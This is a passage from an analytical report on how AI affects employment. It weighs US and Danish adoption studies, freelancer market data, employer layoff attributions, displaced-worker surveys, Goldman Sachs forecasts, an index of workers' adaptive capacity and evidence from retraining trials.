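| Share that adopted | 3.7% of firms | 43% of workplaces in the survey |
| Group at risk | Junior jobs, at any age | Early-career workers |
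| Data end | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Main result | Junior employment 9% lower | Early-career share changed by less than 0.33 points |

The most important difference is probably what counts as adoption. An employer that tells its claims handlers they may use ChatGPT leaves their job much as it was, while one that hires an engineer to connect a model to its claims system may intend to remove part of the job. Some Danish workplaces have doubtless done the latter, but they would be a small minority of those that encourage chatbots, so their effect could be too small to see in the average. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at workplaces that went beyond encouragement and added training and their own chatbot, but even these workplaces may not have redesigned the work.

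The studies also measure different outcomes. Early-career workers are so few that a 10 per cent fall in their employment would cut a Danish workplace's total employment by less than 1 per cent, and the study cannot rule out effects of up to 2 per cent. The null results for average hours and earnings are therefore compatible with a substantial loss for beginners. The result for the early-career share is harder to reconcile with such a loss, because a 9 per cent fall in employment for that group alone would have reduced the share by about 0.7 percentage points. That result might be compatible with the US figure if the American losses were spread over junior staff of all ages.

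The different periods covered by the US and Danish studies do not fully explain their different results. The US decline had already reached 9 per cent by mid-2024, six months before the Danish records end. But neither study covers the AI agents available in 2026, and the gap in the ADP payroll data has continued to widen since both ended. A Danish survey from this year could produce different results.

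Labour laws don't easily explain the difference either. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, and most of the Danish workers in these occupations negotiate pay with their employer every year. The economy is a more plausible explanation, because the US adopters are concentrated in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers adjust for industry, but firms within an industry can differ in how much they overhired.

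Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. This is a reasonable view of the causes, but it is less convincing as a description of what has happened to young people in jobs exposed to AI, because records from the United States, Denmark and Sweden all show their employment falling. Researchers still dispute how much of the fall is due to AI and whether it occurred at the firms that use AI most.

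### Freelancers

Demand can change faster on freelance platforms than in firms. A client who used to pay for product descriptions can stop buying them as soon as ChatGPT writes acceptable ones, without giving notice or waiting for an employee to leave.

Early studies found that freelancers lost work within a year or two of ChatGPT's release. Summarising the research in *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) reports that demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for skills that complement AI held steady or rose. Demirci and colleagues found fewer adverts for work that AI could easily automate. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and earnings, and that the best freelancers lost the most. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they measured the effect of much weaker models. Their data also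 could not show whether freelancers made up the loss with other clients.

More recent data show a change in how clients choose freelancers. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who together completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get in a quarter from their hourly rate and profile, including education, past jobs, skills and client reviews. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. Suppose the average freelancer gets two contracts and the model predicts five for a translator. The method might attribute two of the three extra contracts to the translator's profile and one to a low rate.

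After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of the profile fell by about 7.8 per cent in the most exposed work, relative to work with no exposure, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1 per cent. Both changes are modest, but grew over time and were largest near the end of the data. Freelancers with strong profiles also lost more of their advantage in exposed work, where clients moved further towards cheaper freelancers.

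Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation, meaning that clients come to see workers as interchangeable. If a beginner with a language model can translate a brochure almost as well as someone with 20 years' experience, a client has less reason to pay for the experience. AI-written bids could have a similar effect by making it harder to tell good freelancers from bad ones. But the education, work history and reviews in a profile are separate from bids and harder to fake, so a fall in their value suggests that some clients care less about the difference between freelancers.

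Siddiq and Zhang could reconstruct reviews for each quarter, but they saw each profile and hourly rate only once, in March 2026, and used those to explain choices that clients had made up to five years earlier. This matters if people in exposed work have rewritten their profiles more than others, which is plausible because language models are good at writing profiles. The sample also omits everyone who won their first contract after 2022 and people who had closed their accounts, who may have lost the most work.

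On Upwork, AI seems to weaken the position of experienced freelancers, while in US firms juniors have lost ground. One possible reason is that a client buys a finished translation and doesn't care how much help the translator needed, whereas an employer has to train and supervise a beginner and may not want to if a model can do the beginner's tasks. Another possible reason is that freelancers can cut their rates to win work. A graduate applying to an insurer usually faces a fixed starting salary and can't offer to work for less.

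## Surveys of job losses and of displaced workers

Payroll records show that a job was lost but not why, so another approach is to ask employers and workers. Employers often give a reason when they announce layoffs, and workers can describe how they lost a job and what happened next. Their answers are more direct evidence than a comparison of occupations, but employers may prefer one explanation to another, and workers often don't know the real reason.

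### Cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. It counted 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 per cent, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. Through September, they had blamed AI for 120,136.

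In 2025 AI accounted for less than 5 per cent of announced job cuts. Its share has since grown so much partly because the total number of cuts fell. The US government made mass layoffs in 2025, and announced cuts in government have since dropped by 92 per cent. But the number of cuts blamed on AI also rose by 160 per cent.

The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. Much of the November increase may come from one company's plan, which will take four years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts in November, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. CME Group (2026) advises caution with the tally because it does not separate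 imminent layoffs from later ones.

Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, says that insurers and makers of consumer products have joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

These numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off or discharged about 1.6 million people in September. At that rate, the cuts blamed on AI amount to less than 1 per cent of this year's layoffs, even if employers make all of those cuts.

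### Why employers may blame AI too often or too rarely

A company with falling sales may prefer to attribute its job cuts to automation. The market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it", Challenger told WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists. Other companies cut jobs to pay for AI. According to CME Group, Challenger says the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI is replacing the jobs. If an insurer dismisses 20 claims handlers to pay for AI computing and the remaining staff work longer hours, 20 people have lost their jobs because of spending on AI. But this is not displacement as defined here, because no technology has taken over the work.

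Employers can also blame AI too rarely. An insurer that reorganises its claims department around a language model can truthfully call the layoffs "restructuring", a separate category in the tally, and may prefer that word to avoid alarming the remaining staff. If it instead stops replacing people who resign, it has no layoffs to announce. Cutting jobs this way may be common, since the employers that Anthropic interviewed described few layoffs but less hiring.

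Most employers probably can't yet replace many people with AI. Only 23 per cent of US establishments use it in any of their regular work, according to a Goldman Sachs research note that 赵 summarises in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*. Some of the cuts blamed on AI may therefore be based on what managers expect it to do.

### What workers say

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to ask 1,250 employed US adults about AI in summer 2026. His Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent said they had received a promotion they linked to AI. On each question, between 3 and 4 per cent were unsure.

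Three per cent of the sample is only about 38 people, but the SmarterArticles blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) calculates that 3 per cent of all US workers would be 4.9 million. That number is hard to believe. The official survey described below implies that about 5 million people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025, for any of the reasons it covers, were working again in January 2026, and AI is very unlikely to have caused nearly all of those losses. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be about 2 per cent, which would still be more than 3 million people.

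Some of Dixon's respondents may have counted losses that the official survey leaves out, such as the end of a freelance contract. Respondents also had seven more months in which to lose a job, and some may have blamed AI for a loss that had another cause. But the poll excluded everyone who was out of work. About a third of the people in the official survey were not working, so if the same was true of people displaced by AI, the poll missed about a third of them.

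By contrast, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers in a Gallup survey from February 2026 named AI or automation as the main reason, while 15 per cent cited restructuring (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*). But in a ResumeGenius survey of 1,000 laid-off workers, 53 per cent believed that automation or AI had contributed to their layoff, and 22 per cent said their employer had confirmed it.

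The wording of the questions explains part of the difference, because AI can contribute to a layoff without being the main reason for it. A worker whose department was restructured around a language model could truthfully answer "restructuring" to Gallup and "yes" to ResumeGenius. ResumeGenius also used a commercial online panel that people choose to join, so its sample may be less representative. The estimates range from 1 to 53 per cent, so workers' own explanations are a poor way to count displacement.

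Revell's headline refers to another result, that 62 per cent of laid-off workers did not use AI. This does not establish that using AI protects people from layoffs, because those workers may have worked in places where AI was of little use and business was bad.

None of these surveys can count people like the hotel receptionist, who cannot report losing a job that the insurer never offered.

### The official survey of displaced workers

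Every two years since 1984, the US government has added questions about job loss to its monthly household survey. This Displaced Worker Supplement covers jobs that people aged 20 and over lost in the previous three calendar years. The official reasons for displacement are closures, slack work and abolished positions. AI is not among them, so someone whose work a model had taken over would probably choose "abolished position".

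The latest supplement, from January 2026, counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) gives most detail for the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years. Employers had abolished the position or shift in 44 per cent of these cases. In January 2026, 66 per cent of the group were employed, 18 per cent were unemployed and 16 per cent were not looking or not available for work.

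Age makes a large difference:

| Age | Working again in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

Many of the oldest workers will have retired, some by choice. The percentages also combine people who had up to three years to find a job with people who had only a few weeks. If more of the losses came late in the period, the percentages would fall even if nobody took longer to find work.

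These rates hardly changed from the previous survey, but among people who lost a full-time job and found another, the share earning at least as much as before fell from about 62 per cent to about 49 per cent. AI could have contributed to this drop by making some skills less valuable. But the earlier group was looking for work when employers were short of staff and pay was rising quickly, so the 62 per cent may have been unusually high.

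The official figures show no statistically significant difference in re-employment between people who lost office jobs and those who lost jobs in production and transport. The share working again was 69 per cent for sales and office occupations and 65 per cent both for management and professional occupations and for production and transport. The categories are also very broad. "Management, professional, and related" includes both programmers and nurses, so a bad year for programmers could easily be missed in the average.

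### Losing a job that AI could do

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a narrower comparison that Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs, made using the same survey. The data cover more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost a job since the start of 2025 that was highly exposed to AI took about a month longer to find a new one than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the loss.

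People can lose jobs that are exposed to AI for reasons unrelated to AI. If an insurer closes an office because it has lost customers, for example, its claims handlers still count as displaced from exposed jobs. They may also take longer to find work because other insurers are hiring few people. AI could be one reason for the weak hiring, so the month's delay in finding work might partly reflect AI even if AI caused none of the original job losses. The case that AI caused the delay would be stronger if people from the same occupations had found work as quickly as everyone else before language models spread.

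The estimates are also less certain than they appear. If roughly equal numbers lost jobs each year, only about 1,500 people in the data lost one in 2025, and fewer still lost an exposed job. Hardly any of them had lost their job a full year before the January 2026 survey, so the one-year figure must rely on people who lost jobs very early in 2025, or on a projection.

Exposed workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer and went through fewer temporary jobs than the older group. The sample is small, so the two-week difference could be due to chance. Older people also take longer to find work whatever job they have lost, so the five weeks measure the effect of exposure only if the workers being compared are of similar age.

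Mei finds the delay comparable to those that followed earlier waves of technology. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Mei and Jessica Rindels, also of Goldman Sachs, that followed more than 20,000 people in long-running government surveys. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most. In the ten years after people lost jobs in these occupations, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if three workers each earned $50,000 at the start and the one who was never displaced earned $60,000 after ten years, the one displaced by technology would earn about $55,000 and the one displaced for another reason about $57,500.

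Mei and Rindels attribute much of the loss to people taking jobs that were more routine and required fewer analytical and social skills. The technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable to other employers. Losses were about half as large among younger, college-educated and urban workers, who changed occupation more easily. Even so, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later. Researchers will not know until the mid-2030s whether people displaced in 2025 suffer ten-year losses of this size.

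### A forecast from past technologies

In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, who co-leads Goldman Sachs' global economics team, forecast that up to 9 per cent of workers could be "displaced during the AI transition", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs starts from an assumption that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 per cent. In the past, each 1 per cent rise in productivity due to technology has added up to 0.6 percentage points to total separations and taken about 0.2 points off hiring, by 赵's summary. If AI has the same effects,

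15 × 0.6 = 9 per cent of workers are displaced, and

15 × 0.2 = 3 per cent is the further loss of employment from slower hiring.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed productivity gain, so halving the gain to 7.5 per cent would halve displacement to 4.5 per cent of workers. Goldman Sachs' previous estimate was 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14, and it also assumed a 15 per cent gain. The increase to 9 per cent therefore seems to come from a change of method rather than a larger expected productivity gain. "Displaced" is broader here than in the official survey, because separations include resignations.

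In Goldman Sachs' podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, recorded before the note, Briggs estimates that the 9 per cent amounts to 15 million people over ten years. That would add 1.5 million a year to the roughly 2.5 million displaced workers that the official survey has recently averaged. Briggs expects this to raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point in any year, and new jobs to absorb these workers eventually. US employers create about 30 million jobs a year, so a 5 per cent increase would add 1.5 million, as many as the extra workers displaced each year.

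The economist Daron Acemoglu, interviewed in the same podcast, doubts that job creation must always match job destruction. But he expects the net loss over the next five years to be smaller than 2 to 4 per cent, because few employers have reliable software that applies AI to their own work. Neil Thompson of MIT says that a model can be capable of a task long before an employer has given it the necessary records and found it worth the cost. Their objections concern how quickly employers adopt AI, which the 15 per cent assumption does not specify. Briggs estimates that AI currently reduces job growth by only 10,000 to 15,000 a month.

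Companies seem to put off automation layoffs until business is bad. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and was otherwise stable. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had hit hardest, including photo processors, bank tellers and insurance underwriters. Their employment fell by an average of 25 per cent in five years, and by about 4 per cent more for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate. Because Briggs chose the worst-hit occupations, these figures are a poor guide to what will happen in a typical exposed occupation.

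In most of the 25 occupations, jobs disappeared mainly because more people left or lost them. Separation rates rose in 19 occupations, by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7. Goldman Sachs therefore recommends watching layoffs for early signs of AI's effect. Payroll data since 2022 show the opposite pattern, with less hiring of young people in exposed jobs and no relative rise in separations, so anyone who watched only layoffs would have missed most of the change so far. This may be because the United States has not had a recession since language models spread, or because AI does more of beginners' work than earlier technologies did. These explanations will be hard to tell apart until there is a recession.

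### Young applicants and older job losers

The payroll records suggest that young people are worst affected, while Goldman Sachs finds that older workers recover more slowly. Both can be true, because the supplement covers only people who had a job to lose. A 23-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old never to get a claims job. The 50-year-old will probably keep hers, but if she loses it, employers outside insurance may not pay for what she has learned in 20 years in the industry.

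Which age group loses more work depends on how many people are affected and for how long. Suppose that, because of AI, ten of every 100 young applicants fail to get claims work and two of every 100 older handlers lose their jobs. If each of the young people finds other work after two months and each of the older ones after a year, the young group loses 20 months of work per 100 people and the older group loses 24.

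The quick recovery of younger displaced workers may also be misleading. Anyone under 25 who had an exposed job in 2025 was hired when employers were taking on few people that age, and may be a stronger candidate than most. Their success in finding another job is therefore weak evidence of the prospects of graduates who have never had one. For older workers, the main danger is a recession. If employers then go from hiring less to laying people off, as Briggs expects, many more older workers will be looking for jobs while few employers are hiring.

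## Retraining and moves to other occupations

People who lose a job that AI can do may have to change occupation. The trials of online suggestions found that good information can help people start the move. To complete it, they also need skills that carry over, money to live on, vacancies within reach and often a credential that employers trust.

If the hotel receptionist took a full-time 15-week course and then searched for work for four months, she would go without a wage for about seven and a half months. Savings would let her do this, although there is little evidence that people who can afford to search longer end up with better pay. Age and place also matter. One US study found that people aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44, and a Swedish study found that displaced workers lost much more income in thinly populated areas.

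### An index of adaptive capacity

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review this research and combine four of the conditions into an index for 356 US occupations, which employ 96 per cent of workers. The first is the typical worker's savings and other liquid assets, minus unsecured debts. The second is the density of jobs in the places where people in the occupation live, and the third is the share of them aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. The fourth is how well their skills transfer to other occupations. For occupation *i*, transferability is

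*T*ᵢ = Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ)*s*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ).

*E*ⱼ is the number of jobs in occupation *j*, *g*ⱼ is its projected growth over ten years, and *s*ᵢⱼ measures how similar the two occupations are in skills and activities. Suppose the receptionist had only two alternatives. Claims work has 200,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.9, but will shrink by 10 per cent. Care work has 300,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.5, and will grow by 20 per cent. Her transferability is

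(180,000 × 0.9 + 360,000 × 0.5) / (180,000 + 360,000) ≈ 0.63.

Without the projections it would be 0.66, because the occupation that suits her better is the one in decline.

Manning and Aguirre express each component as a distance from the average, give all four equal weight and rank the results. An occupation at the 75th percentile scores higher than the occupations of 75 per cent of US workers.

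They then compare this ranking with the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed quarter of workers, 37.1 million people, are in occupations with scores of at least 46 per cent. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If adaptive capacity were unrelated to exposure, about 9.3 million would be in the bottom quarter.

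General office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up more than four-fifths of the 6.1 million. About 86 per cent of the group are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Workers in the group are most common in college towns and state capitals, which employ many administrative staff, but the differences between places are small. In nine out of ten local labour markets, they hold between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent of jobs.

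The figure of 6.1 million depends heavily on the cut-off. Receptionists and insurance claims clerks are at the 30th percentile, just above the bottom quarter. Moving the cut-off there would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists. Another version of the study by Manning and Aguirre, which covers 300 occupations, counts only 3.3 million. In both versions, around 70 per cent of the most exposed workers have above-average adaptive capacity, so that finding is firmer than the count of vulnerable people.

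### Equal exposure, unequal prospects

Occupations with much the same exposure can be at opposite ends of the index:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
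| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Exposed workers score well mainly because they have more money and live where there are more jobs. Across occupations, exposure correlates with savings at 0.59 and with job density at 0.43, but with transferable skills at only 0.23. Exposed occupations also have slightly more workers aged 55 and over. A financial analyst who loses her job can therefore afford to wait for a good offer, but changing occupations may not be much easier for her than for a clerk.

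The index is an informed guess about who would struggle. The official survey of displaced workers gives it little support so far, since office workers were about as likely as professionals to be working again. Clerks may still have suffered more hardship or taken worse jobs.

Occupational averages also hide large differences between workers. Software developers score well on the index, but a graduate looking for a first programming job may have debts instead of savings, and payroll records suggest that beginners have lost the most openings. Manning and colleagues add that the index suits isolated job losses better than a shock to many related occupations at once. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and claims clerks together, their similar skills would help them less in moving to another job.

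### Retraining people from exposed jobs

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines publicly funded training in the United States, including nursing degrees and data analysis courses. The study began with 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023. Local offices had recorded people's occupations for only 22 per cent of these, and after further exclusions the main analysis covers 108,215.

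The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who had only received help with job search. Both came from the same broad field and equally exposed occupations, and left the programme in the same year. Over the nine months after training, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more a quarter (in 2010 prices) than their matches, a gain of roughly 14 per cent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more.

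Gains also depended on the occupation people trained for. Those who aimed at highly exposed occupations gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for all trainees from exposed jobs. That average includes them, so the gap with those who aimed at less exposed work is probably wider.

Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may favour people who seem likely to succeed. The two groups had similar earnings beforehand even though the researchers had not matched them on earnings, which is reassuring, but past earnings don't show how motivated people were. The main exposure measure also differs from the one by Eloundou and colleagues. It rates how suitable tasks were for machine learning in 2017 and puts cashiers in the top fifth, so some of the results may be about older kinds of automation.

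In a revised version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues extend the data to 2024. The gain for trainees from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because more of the benefit came from moves into less exposed work. Courses that teach skills complementary to AI played a smaller part. Employers were short of staff in those years and may have been more willing to hire newly trained applicants, so the same courses could bring smaller gains in late 2026, when hiring is slow. However, the first version cites a review of more than 200 evaluations, which suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

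Hyman and colleagues also call 25 to 40 per cent of occupations "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them and retrain tend to move into work that is both better paid and more exposed to AI. Among individual trainees, 26 to 28 per cent meet this test on the main measure, hardly more than the 25 per cent who would meet it by chance if pay and exposure were unrelated and each as likely to fall as to rise. The test is therefore weak evidence that people can retrain for work that uses AI heavily.

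### Ten years after a training course

WorkAdvance avoids the problem of caseworkers choosing the trainees because it was a randomised trial. It assigned 2,564 low-income US adults either to a programme that prepared them for a particular local industry or to a control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study*. Four non-profits ran the programmes. One of them, Per Scholas, trained people in New York for information technology jobs and has since tested the AI tutor and career coach described earlier. The others covered fields such as health care, transport and manufacturing.

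Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) gives the ten-year results for the 700 people in the Per Scholas part of the trial. Per Scholas screened applicants for their ability to finish, taught them for 15 weeks, placed them with employers it knew well and coached them after they had started work. Employers also helped to design the course. (Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the long-term follow-up.)

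In the eighth year, people offered the programme earned $5,466 more than the control group, a gain of 15 per cent. By the tenth year the difference was $1,971, or 5 per cent, and no longer statistically significant. The effect may have faded, but estimates also become less precise as people's earnings spread out. The total gain over ten years was about $42,000 per person, for a programme that cost $5,754 in 2013.

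From the fifth year on, the two groups were about equally likely to have a job, so the later gains came from better-paid work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) finds the same for programmes of this kind. It suggests that the gains come from teaching skills that are useful to many employers and that a certificate can prove. An employer has little reason to teach such skills, because a rival could then hire the trained worker away.

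Few other programmes have done as well. At the seven-year follow-up, the other three WorkAdvance providers had smaller, statistically insignificant gains in average earnings, and MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* concludes that not all training of this type raises earnings. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term 9- and 11-year earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* describes another lasting success, in Texas. Abt Associates' *Summary and Insights from the Ten PACE and HPOG 1.0 Job Training* reviews trials in which most programmes greatly increased the number of people with a credential, but only one, Year Up, had raised earnings after three years.

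The skills employers pay for can also change. In the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas trained people for jobs such as help-desk technician, and AI can now do part of that work. Per Scholas has since added courses for data centres and advanced manufacturing, according to its *Annual Report 2026*. The trial cannot show whether these courses will benefit trainees as much as the computing courses did ten years ago.

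### Where displaced workers and students are going

There seems to be no national figure for the share of displaced workers who end up in jobs as exposed to AI as their old ones. In the first version of the study by Hyman and colleagues, most trainees moved into occupations at least as exposed as those they had left, and only a small share stayed in the same occupation. The jobs people can most easily get are similar to their old ones, so AI is likely to affect both in similar ways.

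The receptionist's plan to become a claims handler is an example. Based on the nearest occupations that Manning and Aguirre list, her exposure would fall only from 58 per cent to 54 per cent, and her adaptive capacity would not improve. The move could still be right for her if insurers are hiring and hotels are not. But software that recommends the moves earlier job seekers made, as in the Dutch and Danish trials, could steer many people from one exposed occupation to another unless it also accounted for likely changes in demand.

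Students can change direction before they spend years in an occupation, and many are avoiding computing. In autumn 2026, enrolment in US computer and information science fell by 12.4 per cent at four-year colleges, 12.3 per cent at two-year colleges and 10.4 per cent at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2 per cent at four-year colleges and 4.3 per cent at two-year colleges.

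Fear of AI is a likely reason for the fall in computer science enrolment, but enrolment counts don't record why students chose a subject. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, the cost of study and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The loan limits could explain part of the fall at graduate level but not the fall among undergraduates. National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* reports that the decline had begun by autumn 2025. Some students may have chosen a related subject instead. National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* describes rapid growth in data science and analytics, which had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025.

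Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs also finds students increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed and faster-growing occupations. This is a sensible response to what they can see now, but someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030. By then, more nursing graduates may be competing for the same posts, and computing graduates may face less competition because there are fewer of them.

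### What a language model can help with

A language model is most likely to help where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. It can explain to the receptionist which of her skills an insurer would value and what a licence requires. It can also help people study. The AI tutor at Per Scholas helped learners earn a certificate, but there are no data on whether it improved their job prospects or pay. The trials that Abt Associates reviewed are a good reason not to assume that more certificates will mean higher earnings.

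A tutor available in the evening could also plausibly let someone keep a job while retraining, and so need less savings. The Per Scholas results don't test this, because they come from people already on a course. For a full-time course, a chatbot could help the receptionist find a grant or claim benefits, but somebody still has to provide the money. A chatbot also cannot create vacancies in a small college town where the university has stopped hiring secretaries.

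Employers' trust is harder to replace with software. Per Scholas selected its trainees, and the employers who hired them had helped decide what they learned. The trial tested the whole program, so its results do not separate the effect of the teaching from that of the introductions to employers. If most of the gain came from the introductions, an AI tutor that prepared someone at home for the same exam would provide only a small part of the benefit.
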